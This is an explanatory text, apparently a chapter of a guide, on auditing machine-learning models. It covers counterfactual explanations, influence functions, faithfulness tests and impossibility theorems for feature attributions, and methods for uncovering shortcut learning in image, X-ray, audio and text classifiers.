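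*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) treats the two versions as answers to different questions, which seems right. If x₁ is a postcode and x₂ is ethnicity, independent filling correctly shows that the model doesn't use ethnicity directly. Realistic filling shows that ethnicity carries information about the score. That matters if the auditor suspects a proxy, but reporting it as the model "using" ethnicity would be false. An audit report should state which version produced its numbers.

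### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank telling an applicant that it refused them a loan because their income was £30,000 and that it would have agreed at £45,000. The applicant learns something useful without needing to understand the model.

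Suppose the bank in the worked example refuses anyone whose risk is above 13%. The applicant's counterfactual is that without the missed payment, her risk would have been 12% and she would have got the loan. Lower debts alone would have left her risk at 14%, still above the limit. If the limit were 15%, either change alone would have been enough, and the bank would have to choose which one to tell her about.

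For models with many features, Wachter and colleagues search for a new input x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the desired output and d measures how far x′ is from the real case. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. Their preferred distance adds up the changes in all the features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies. This favours changing a few features and leaving the rest alone, which makes the result easier to read.

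The explanation depends heavily on how the search measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When the search used raw distances, the smallest change that gave this student an average prediction raised the grade average to 8.4, which is impossible. With the distance the researchers preferred, the smallest change raised the exam score to 34.9 and left the grades unchanged.

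For the two black students in the same example, the counterfactual required a better exam score and being white. This is direct evidence that the network's prediction depended on race. But the counterfactuals for white students did not mention race, though the same network had scored them. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves a protected feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant. In the loan example, for instance, the applicant's counterfactual mentions only the missed payment, even though her debts raised her score by 8 points.

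Counterfactuals are therefore more useful to an applicant than to an auditor. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be better at finding systematic bias than explanations of single decisions. Their method also changes each feature without changing the others, so the advice may be unrealistic. For example, someone who takes a better-paid job to raise their income may lose points for changing employer.

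### Ranking training examples by influence

All the methods so far explain an output by its input. An auditor may also want to know which training examples made the model behave as it does. The direct way to find out is to remove one example, retrain the model and see what changes, but doing this for every example would take far too long.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate the result without retraining. If the model learned from n examples, removing example z changes the error on a test case by roughly

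(1/n) · ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Each ∇L lists how the error on that example would change with a slight change to each of the model's parameters. H is a table of second derivatives that measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. A positive result means the example helped, since the error would rise without it.

In the loan example, suppose the estimate of 22% came from 50 past borrowers with both problems, 11 of whom defaulted. Without one of the defaulters, the estimate would be 10/49, or 20.4%. The same approximation, applied to the prediction instead of the error, also gives 20.4%. Koh and Liang tested the method on a model that recognises handwritten digits. They retrained the model without each of the 500 training images that had the largest estimated influence on one misclassified digit, removing one image at a time. The real changes in error closely matched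 the estimates. This is good evidence that the method works for removing single examples from a simple model, but weaker evidence that it works for large networks or for removing whole groups.

Influential examples don't always look similar to the case they affect. Koh and Liang found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to recognise another 7, because the model represented the two images very differently. A high rank doesn't mean that an example is faulty. The records of the 11 defaulters may all be correct, in which case deleting them would make the model worse. The ranking gives the auditor a short list of records to check by hand.

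### Choosing a method

The table lists the methods with the access each one needs. Queries means being able to submit inputs and see the outputs.

| Method | Question answered | Access needed | Typical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | How much does the model's accuracy depend on this feature? | Queries, data with known outcomes | Concluding that the model ignores a feature with a low score |
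| Partial dependence | How does the average output change with this feature? | Queries, sample of inputs | Reading a flat average as no effect on anyone |
| LIME | Which components matter most in a simple model fitted around this case? | Queries | Reporting the result for a single kernel width |
| SHAP | How can the difference between this output and a baseline be divided among the features? | Queries, baseline data | Treating a feature's share as the effect of changing it |
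| Saliency map | Which inputs would change the output most if they changed slightly? | Gradients | Treating a zero as proof that an input is irrelevant |
| Integrated gradients | How does each input contribute along a path from the baseline? | Gradients, a baseline | Using a baseline that resembles the feature of interest |
| Counterfactual | What small change would have led to a different decision? | Queries; gradients speed up the search | Assuming that features it leaves unchanged played no part |
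| Influence ranking | Which training examples affected this prediction most? | Gradients, second derivatives, training data | Assuming that influential examples are faulty |

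## Checking that an explanation is true to the model

SHAP, LIME and saliency maps return an answer for any model, and a wrong answer can look as sensible as a right one. Checking that the scores add up doesn't help with SHAP or integrated gradients. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods designed to have this property pass the check trivially. An auditor needs tests that an unfaithful explanation could fail.

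### Randomising the model

If an explanation describes what a network learned, destroying that learning should change the explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image networks with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and redrew the saliency maps after each step.

Plain gradient maps changed when parts of the network were randomized, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They also looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

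With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several layers, but the signs of the scores had changed. When signs were included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately, and *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports the same drop. The outline survives because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which leaves the photo visible in the map. An auditor should therefore calculate this correlation rather than judge the map by eye.

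In another version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them. If an explanation looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it can't be describing a relationship between images and labels.

However, the result depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes images with two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these images, so one failure isn't enough to reject a method for every task. A pass is weak evidence too, since a method that got every sign backwards would also pass if its output changed with the weights.

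### Deleting the top-ranked features

An auditor who can only query the model can delete the features that an explanation ranks highest and measure how far the output falls. Researchers call this fall comprehensiveness, and a larger one is better. The auditor can also keep only the top features and delete the rest. This tests sufficiency, for which a smaller fall is better.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can conflict. Suppose a bank adds 8 points to an applicant's risk for a missed payment or high debts, with nothing extra for having both, and 2 points for a recent change of address. An applicant with all three has 10 points. One explanation names the missed payment as the main reason, and another names the change of address. The first scores better on sufficiency, because the missed payment alone gives 8 points and the change of address only 2. The second scores better on comprehensiveness,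 because deleting the change of address removes 2 points, while deleting the missed payment removes none, as the high debts still add the 8.

A third measure, infidelity, compares the change that the scores predict with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

The test's result depends on which changes the tester makes. The table uses the earlier loan model, f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, and the same applicant, who has both a missed payment and high debts.

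| Problem removed | Actual fall in risk | SHAP's prediction (7 and 5) | Gradient's prediction (10 and 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| High debts | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Both | 12 | 12 | 18 |

The gradient is perfect if the tester removes one problem at a time, and SHAP is perfect if the tester always removes both. Some tests, such as the faithfulness estimate in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026), which runs from −1 to 1, measure only how well the scores track the changes. If such a test uses a correlation and removes one problem at a time, both explanations get the highest possible score.

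In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the tester has to justify three choices based on the setting: which changes to make, what response counts as favourable, and how to combine the results. Their example is the notice of principal reasons that American lenders must send when they refuse credit. They examined one bank's proposed procedure for picking the reasons and found that the purpose of the notice supported some of the procedure's choices but left others open. So if a company says its explanations passed a faithfulness test, the auditor should ask which changes the test made.

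Deletion also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, blanked out a random 90% of the pixels in each photo, and a network's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photos with the same kind of damage scored 63.5%, so most of the drop came from the photos being unfamiliar to the first network rather than from lost information.

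The ROAR (remove and retrain) benchmark tests an explanation method by deleting the pixels it ranks highest, training a new network, and measuring how much accuracy falls. Gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods did far better by making maps from many noisy copies of a photo and combining the maps' squares or taking their variance.

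But ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the deleted area. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random deletion on bird photos, neither of which used any information about the model. With 90% of each photo deleted, accuracy was 62% when the deleted pixels were scattered and 5% when they formed a single rectangle. In the 2026 version of the paper, blurring a saliency map improved its ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though blurring can't add information about the model. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that their two best methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of those methods' success may come from the shape of what they deleted. ROAR also tests a new network, which may rely on different features from the one under audit.

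Madsen and colleagues consider an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of changing the input and the model's training included inputs altered in the same way. A developer can meet the second condition by hiding some inputs during training, but an auditor of a finished model can't change how it was trained and should therefore use only changes that leave the input realistic.

With a language model, researchers can test an explanation by changing internal features instead of deleting words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a test on 116 features from a sparse autoencoder. The rank correlation between the size of a feature's SHAP score and the size of its real effect was 0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network. SHAP's scores could therefore help a little in choosing which features to examine,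 but they showed no significant ability to predict the direction of a feature's effect. The linear classifier's own weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

### New samples and rival methods

Methods that rely on random samples can give different scores each time. In the loan example, where the missed payment adds 4 or 10 points depending on the order, a SHAP estimate from 100 random orders will typically miss the true value of 7 by about 0.3 points (3/√100). The auditor should increase the sample until the scores settle. Stable scores can still be wrong, though, as with guided backpropagation, which drew the same map every time, even for a network with random weights.

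Different methods can also disagree once their scores are stable. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared six methods, using enough samples that chance should explain little of the disagreement. For a network trained on COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants (a negative rank correlation). For a network that classified news articles, most pairs agreed less than 10% of the time on which word held a given position in the top 11.

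Some measures of agreement between explanation methods are easy to misread. Krishna and colleagues also counted how many of the top five COMPAS features two methods shared. The data has only seven features, so any two lists of five must share at least three, and random lists would share 3.6 on average. An auditor should calculate the overlap expected by chance before treating the measured overlap as reassuring.

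Researchers interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had run into conflicting explanations at work. In a separate study, the researchers showed users conflicting explanations and asked how they would resolve them. In 86% of responses, users relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they had no answer.

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods all fit a simple approximation to the model, but use different neighbourhoods and different definitions of error. Two conflicting explanations can therefore both be correct, like the two in the loan table. Taking a majority vote won't help, because methods with similar mathematics will agree with each other. On COMPAS, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. A disagreement is more useful for deciding which features to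 test directly.

### A dry run on a model with known reasoning

The hardest part of testing an explanation is that nobody knows the right answer. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, got round this by building models that had to rely on a particular feature:

1. They took photos of two similar bird species and assigned the labels by coin toss, so that the birds themselves carried no information.
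2. They altered every photo with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark.
3. They trained a network on the result. If it scored over 95% on new photos, it had to be using the alteration.
4. They measured how much of each explanation fell on the altered area. The right answer was close to 100%.

Of 100 networks, 70 scored over 95%. SHAP was the best of five explanation methods, but on average it put only 69% of its attribution on the altered area. That area covered 40% of the image, so spreading the attribution evenly would have put 40% there. The methods often detected a watermark better than its absence, which is a problem if its absence is the reason for a negative prediction.

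Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights, which a language network uses to combine information from different words. People sometimes read these weights as an explanation. The researchers gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have been using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

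They recommend a dry run of this kind before any real analysis. An auditor of a bank could give past applicants random labels, plant a rule that depends on postcode, and check that the chosen method finds it. The rule must be the only way to predict the label. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) introduced an earlier benchmark and found some methods more prone to false positives than others. Zhou and colleagues object that a model could ignore features the benchmark assumes it uses. *AttributionLab* (2023) avoids this uncertainty with a fully synthetic setting, though its tasks are much simpler than real ones. A method that does well in a dry run may still fail on a model that combines hundreds of features.

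### What the impossibility theorems prove

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues show that some of these failures are unavoidable. Their theorems cover any attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete if the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline.
- It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

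SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Take a model with one feature x, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and use that distribution as the baseline. With only one feature, completeness alone fixes the score:

φ(x) = f(x) − average of f

If f(x) = x, the average output is 0.5, so the SHAP score at x = 0.5 is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. If f(x) = 1 − x, the score at the same point is also 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, even though the output now falls as x increases instead of rising. The score would also be zero for a model that ignores x and always outputs 0.5.

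An auditor who knew that the model was a straight line could solve this by moving to x = 0.8, where the scores are 0.3 and −0.3. This doesn't work if the model can curve. Suppose a third model rises from 0.2 to 0.4 as x goes from 0.7 to 0.9, but its much higher outputs elsewhere bring its average to 0.6. At x = 0.8 its output is 0.3, so its score is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, the same as the falling line's.

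Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this is always possible in a rich enough class of models. For any behaviour near the case in question, and any score, some model has both. Now suppose an auditor uses the score to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling. Let sensitivity be the lowest chance, over all the falling models, that the auditor correctly says "falling", and let specificity be the same for the rising models. Whatever rule the auditor uses,

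sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the score alone can guarantee better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the model class can take the shape in question near the case and be piecewise linear elsewhere, as moderately sized ReLU neural networks can. It also assumes that the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood of the case. The theorem does not cover linear models, whose behaviour most attribution methods identify correctly.

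*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to decision trees. It defines an explanation as informative if it can rule out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the prediction alone leaves open. By this definition, SHAP is uninformative for trees of unlimited depth, and the November 2026 version proves that this holds for any finite number of SHAP explanations. SHAP becomes informative if the auditor knows a limit on the depth. Counterfactuals from an ordinary search have the same weakness, but a counterfactual that is provably the nearest one is informative even for deep trees, because everyone closer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant.

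These guarantees concern the worst case, and explanation methods might do better on models trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues checked this with ten neural networks on each of eight data sets. They measured how well each method predicted whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image test was rather harsh because it treated single pixels as features, while auditors usually care about larger regions, so the tabular results deserve more weight.

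### Asking the model directly

The same paper's solution is to state the question exactly and then query the model until the answer is clear. To tell f(x) = x from f(x) = 1 − x near 0.5, the auditor can submit 0.6 and see whether the output is 0.6 or 0.4. "Does income matter?" is too vague to answer this way, so the auditor could instead ask, "Could raising this applicant's income by up to £2,000, with everything else fixed, change her risk by at least one percentage point?"

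Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries such a question needs. Suppose that the output can't change faster than L per unit of the feature. A bump of height ε must then be about 2ε/L wide, so a random query in a range of width δ hits it with a probability of about 2ε/(Lδ). The chance of finding it within n queries is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each query has a 40% chance of finding the bump, and five queries find it 92% of the time. There are no false alarms, because the output doesn't change if the model doesn't use the feature.

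The number of queries needed grows quickly when features change together. With ten features, a random query has about a 0.4¹⁰ chance of success, or one in 10,000, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries. The auditor of a black box also may not know L, and a tree-based model has no such limit because its output can jump. For one feature, though, the auditor can try every plausible value.

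### The case for keeping attributions

Defenders of SHAP can reply that its zero at x = 0.5 is correct, because SHAP divides up the difference between an output and the average, and here that difference is zero. The mistake is reading the score as a slope. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* advises stating the goal in detail before choosing a method. SHAP can still show which features a model uses, as it did for the model trained on random numbers. Günther and colleagues also say that their results don't make explanations useless, since a heuristic that sometimes misleads can still help people explore data or debug code.

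This reply is sound, but people often draw stronger conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials and took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. By the same reasoning, the function f(x) = x would ignore x. An auditor with 200 features and a limited number of queries can reasonably use SHAP to decide which to vary first, but shouldn't skip postcode just because its score is zero.

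## Finding shortcuts nobody suspected

An auditor who suspects a particular feature can vary it and see whether the output changes, but an accidental shortcut is often a feature nobody thought to vary. Ordinary test data rarely reveal the shortcut, because they usually come from the same source as the training data and also contain it.

### Horses, aeroplanes and X-rays

One image classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag on the photos. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared a deep neural network with this older type of classifier on a public collection of 9,963 photographs. Both recognised horses well. The researchers then made heatmaps by passing each model's output score backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel had a share of it. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse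 and rider, while the older classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photos had a source tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's horse prediction, and pasting it onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse.

Studying thousands of heatmaps one at a time is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the work. Their program shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, groups similar ones and shows a person the groups that stand clearly apart. It sorted the horse photos into four groups: horse and rider, wooden hurdles, tags in upright photos and tags in wide ones. Individual heatmaps had already revealed the tag, so the program only confirmed it. But it also found a new shortcut in the deep network, which had seemed sound. That network accepts only square images, so software fills in the borders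 of other photos. In aeroplane photos the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The researchers had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes.

Chest X-rays contain many more such shortcuts. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC, or ranking accuracy, was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same hospitals but 0.815 at a third. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of X-rays from one of the two training hospitals and 1% from the other. Ranking patients by hospital alone would have given an AUC of 0.861.

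A separate network could identify which of the two hospitals an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. Hiding the token would not have prevented this, because nearly three-quarters of the regions in a typical X-ray from one hospital were each enough to identify that hospital.

Zech and colleagues then varied only the pneumonia rate at each training hospital, keeping the overall rate at 5%. With equal rates, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 at the third hospital. With rates of 9.9% and 0.1%, it rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at the third. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a shortcut. An auditor could have suspected this without any explanation method, because the original network's AUC was only 0.805 within one training hospital and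 0.733 within the other.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) looked for the specific cues that COVID-19 detectors used. They copied the design of several published detectors, which took positive X-rays from journal figures and websites and negative ones from other sources. Anything that distinguished the sources therefore predicted the disease. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the left and right markers and the edges of the image. To find more possible shortcuts, the researchers trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed markers.

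The researchers then swapped markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of negative X-rays lowered them. A model may react to any pasted patch, but swapping random patches of the same size, as a control, had a significantly smaller effect.

The detectors lost half of their predictive performance on data from other hospitals, but DeGrave and colleagues warn that testing at other hospitals can still miss shortcuts. A network can infer a patient's sex from X-rays taken at any hospital. If more men than women have the disease at both hospitals, a detector that relies on sex will do well at both.

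### Planting a shortcut and looking for it

In the horse and COVID-19 cases, a person recognised the cue once a map had highlighted it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for. They planted one of three signals in the training images: a hospital tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. For example, they pasted the tag onto every pre-puberty image used to train a model that sorts X-rays of children's hands into five stages of bone age. They also used knee X-rays and photos of dog breeds.

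To confirm that a model relied on a signal, the researchers added the signal to images that lacked it and that the model had placed outside the target class. The spurious score is the share of these images that then switch to the target class. If adding the tag moves 90 out of 100 hand X-rays to pre-puberty, the score is 0.9. They counted a model as reliant if its score was above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

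They then measured how visually similar the explanations from reliant and normal models were. They counted scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and over 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the tag in hand X-rays. The three gradient methods are plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients.

| Situation | What the measure compares | Three gradient methods | Guided backpropagation |
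|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Reliant model's map of a tagged image, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal | Reliant and normal models' maps of an untagged image | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal models' maps of a tagged image | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 |

A high value is good in the first row and bad in the other two. The methods highlighted the tag in tagged images when the model relied on it, but also, to some extent, when the model didn't. Guided backpropagation was the best at finding a known tag and the worst for false alarms, which makes sense because it draws much the same edges even for a random network. All the methods did poorly on the blur.

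Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown signal. The similarity figures of 0.35 to 0.39 support this less clearly than the researchers suggest, since weak similarity means that the maps of untagged images did differ. Their conclusion still seems right in practice, because an auditor usually has one model and no normal version to compare it with, and two normal models may also produce different maps.

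The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept defined by the user's example images. When they tested for the shortcuts directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist, they could not distinguish the model that relied on a shortcut from the normal one. Influence ranking placed more tagged training images at the top when they started from a tagged test image.

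Finally, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Reliant model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, warning |
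|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV tended to reject the reliant model. SmoothGrad and TCAV made people without a warning more doubtful of it, lowering their median rating from 4 to a neutral 3, but a neutral rating is unlikely to stop a hospital from buying a model. Influence ranking made people as doubtful of the normal model as of the reliant one, so it didn't help them tell the two apart.

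Knowing about the signal mattered so much because, with each method, the auditor has to choose what to examine first. To find the tag with a saliency map, the auditor has to pick a tagged image and ask for an explanation of the pre-puberty class. With TCAV, the auditor has to think of testing tags as a concept and collect examples. Influence ranking has to start from a tagged image. An auditor who doesn't already suspect the tag may never do any of these things.

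An auditor can come across a common cue by chance, without suspecting it beforehand. With a tag in a fifth of horse photos, an auditor who looks at heatmaps for 20 random horse photos has a 99% chance of seeing at least one photo with the tag. If the tag were in one photo out of a hundred, the chance would be 18%.

### Differences people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, got a more hopeful result by replacing the human reader with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, on simple images of shapes. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds using explanations from 70 models of each. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the other 30 of each kind, where guessing would give 50%.

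For integrated gradients, the score was 72% to 83% on one set of images and 99% to 100% on another. On the second set, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the cue and came from unrelated classes. People saw nothing unusual in those maps. Explanations can therefore contain plenty of information about a shortcut even when people can't read it.

This doesn't contradict the study by Adebayo and colleagues, because the classifier had learned from 140 models, some trained with the exact cue it had to detect and some without it. An auditor has no such set of models, and to copy the method would have to guess the cue first and then train many similar models.

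### Proposing a cue and testing it

Methods from 2025 and 2026 depend less on people noticing something odd in a map. They generate specific hypotheses from explanations or the data, then test them or pass them to a person to test.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) deals with cues that an auditor can name but not see, such as a patient's sex in a chest X-ray. Its method, OSCAR, compares the audited model with two others, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex and one trained to predict sex. It divides the images into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model. It then measures how closely the audited model's ranking matches the sex predictor's, after accounting for the balanced model's ranking.

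When the training data linked sex almost perfectly with fluid around the lungs, this partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92. It fell towards zero as the researchers weakened the link. A simpler test would be to check whether sex can be read from the model's internal numbers, but this can mislead because a model can contain information that it doesn't use. In a similar experiment on photos of faces, gender was almost as readable from the balanced model (an AUC of 0.97) as from the biased one (0.98).

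OSCAR requires labels for the attribute, and it can't suggest an attribute that nobody has named. Agreement about regions is also only a correlation, since two models may use the same part of an image for different reasons. A follow-up paper, *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), groups the maps of individual images, because one map for a whole data set can hide shortcuts that appear in different places in different images. This method still needs a known attribute.

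Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, look for shortcuts by studying the model's mistakes. In one test, 95% of the birds in the training photos appear on a matching background, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. Their program first splits the model's activations into about ten concepts per class. When the model mistakes a waterbird for a landbird, the program calculates which small change to the activations would correct the error. If the model relies on backgrounds, the change strengthens the concept for sea rather than concepts for the bird itself. When the model mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the correction weakens the sea concept. A concept that consistently behaves this way gets a high bias score.

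Suppressing the high-scoring concepts raised accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background from 46% to 64%. Suppressing random concepts didn't help. On photos of faces, where blond hair was correlated with being female, the method picked out the shape and length of hair, which nobody had labelled. The method needs access to the model's activations and gradients, and enough errors to learn from. It can miss cues spread across the whole image.

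*Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) presents a program that describes possible shortcuts in words. It masks short stretches of a recording to find which ones the classifier's answer depends on. Six audio-language models describe those stretches, and a language model picks out descriptions that recur in one class but not in others. A concept is kept only if at least three of the six models agree on it.

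The researchers trained classifiers on five pairs of sounds that occurred together, such as applause with laughter. Four classifiers performed significantly worse without the second sound, which showed that they had learned the shortcut. The program clearly named three of these shortcuts: laughter for applause, male speech for cars, and speaking for liquids. For birds with wind, it reported only a "continuous sound", so someone would have to play the clips to identify the wind. The fifth classifier had not learned to use clocks to recognise dogs, and the program reported no clock, which is reassuring but only one case. The program also listed an explosion among the concepts for ordinary applause, apparently because the audio-language models misidentified the sound, so an auditor should test its suggestions before reporting them.

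### UNMASK, step by step

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a program that tests its own suggestions by editing the input. Their main example is a classifier that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The program works as follows:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains "never" or "no".
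2. The program checks the code, merges near-duplicates and runs every pattern on the examples.
3. It tests whether each pattern goes with a label, allowing for the number of patterns tried, and repeats the test on separate examples. The word "never" has an odds ratio of 2.86, which means that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it is present.
4. It looks at examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, and keeps the pattern if the classifier chooses that label more often than it does without the pattern.
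5. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern but keep the correct answer. "The committee never approved the plan" might become "The committee rejected the plan", which still contradicts a first sentence about approval. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the answer is the same.
6. The program runs the classifier on both versions and averages the change:

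Δp = p(associated label, edited version) − p(associated label, original)

It reports a shortcut if the probability falls by more than 0.03 on average and the fall is statistically significant.

Ten patterns reached the later steps. The program confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with more training. Neither model depended on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, though its odds ratio of about 10 would have put it near the top of a list of correlations in the data.

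For film reviews, the program found many words that predicted a positive or negative label, but it confirmed none of the 13 it could test as shortcuts. This is the right result, because such words express the opinion the classifier is supposed to detect, and a synonym works just as well. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of the edited sentence pairs and found that 94 kept the correct answer.

The researchers chose BERT and RoBERTa for the main tests partly because their shortcuts are well documented, so these tests show that UNMASK can rediscover known shortcuts. A more realistic test used online comments, where mentions of certain groups correlate with the label "toxic". Without labels for the eight groups, UNMASK found patterns that covered six of them but missed men and women. It can't find shortcuts, such as writing style, that a short piece of code can't express. It also often removes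 several patterns in one edit, so the measured change may overstate the effect of each.

### A procedure for an audit

An auditor can apply the same approach to most systems, starting with a list of candidate cues. Some come from people who know how the data were collected, such as radiographers who would know which hospitals use metal tokens. Others come from heatmaps, preferably grouped by a program, and from the model's mistakes. The auditor should also compare accuracy within each hospital, scanner type or other source with accuracy on the pooled data. A large gap suggests a shortcut even if no one can see the cue.

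The auditor next makes pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue. Suppose the auditor of a knee X-ray model takes 500 images that have no hospital tag and that the model calls healthy. Adding the tag changes the answer to arthritis in 90 of them, and adding a blank patch of the same size does so in 15. The tag itself therefore raises the rate of arthritis answers by about 15 percentage points, (90 − 15)/500. The auditor should also remove the tag from images that have one. Removal may have little effect if other marks identify the same hospital, so a small change in one direction doesn't rule out that the model uses the tag.

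The number of pairs limits what the auditor can conclude. If a cue changes the answer in 1% of cases, 300 pairs will include at least one change about 95% of the time, while 50 pairs will include one only about 40% of the time. An auditor who tries dozens of cues should use new images to confirm any apparent effect, since a few cues will look important by chance.

Some cues are too spread out to edit. In the X-rays, for example, the hospital could be identified from most regions of the image. The auditor then needs data in which the cue no longer predicts the label, such as X-rays from hospitals with equal rates of the disease.

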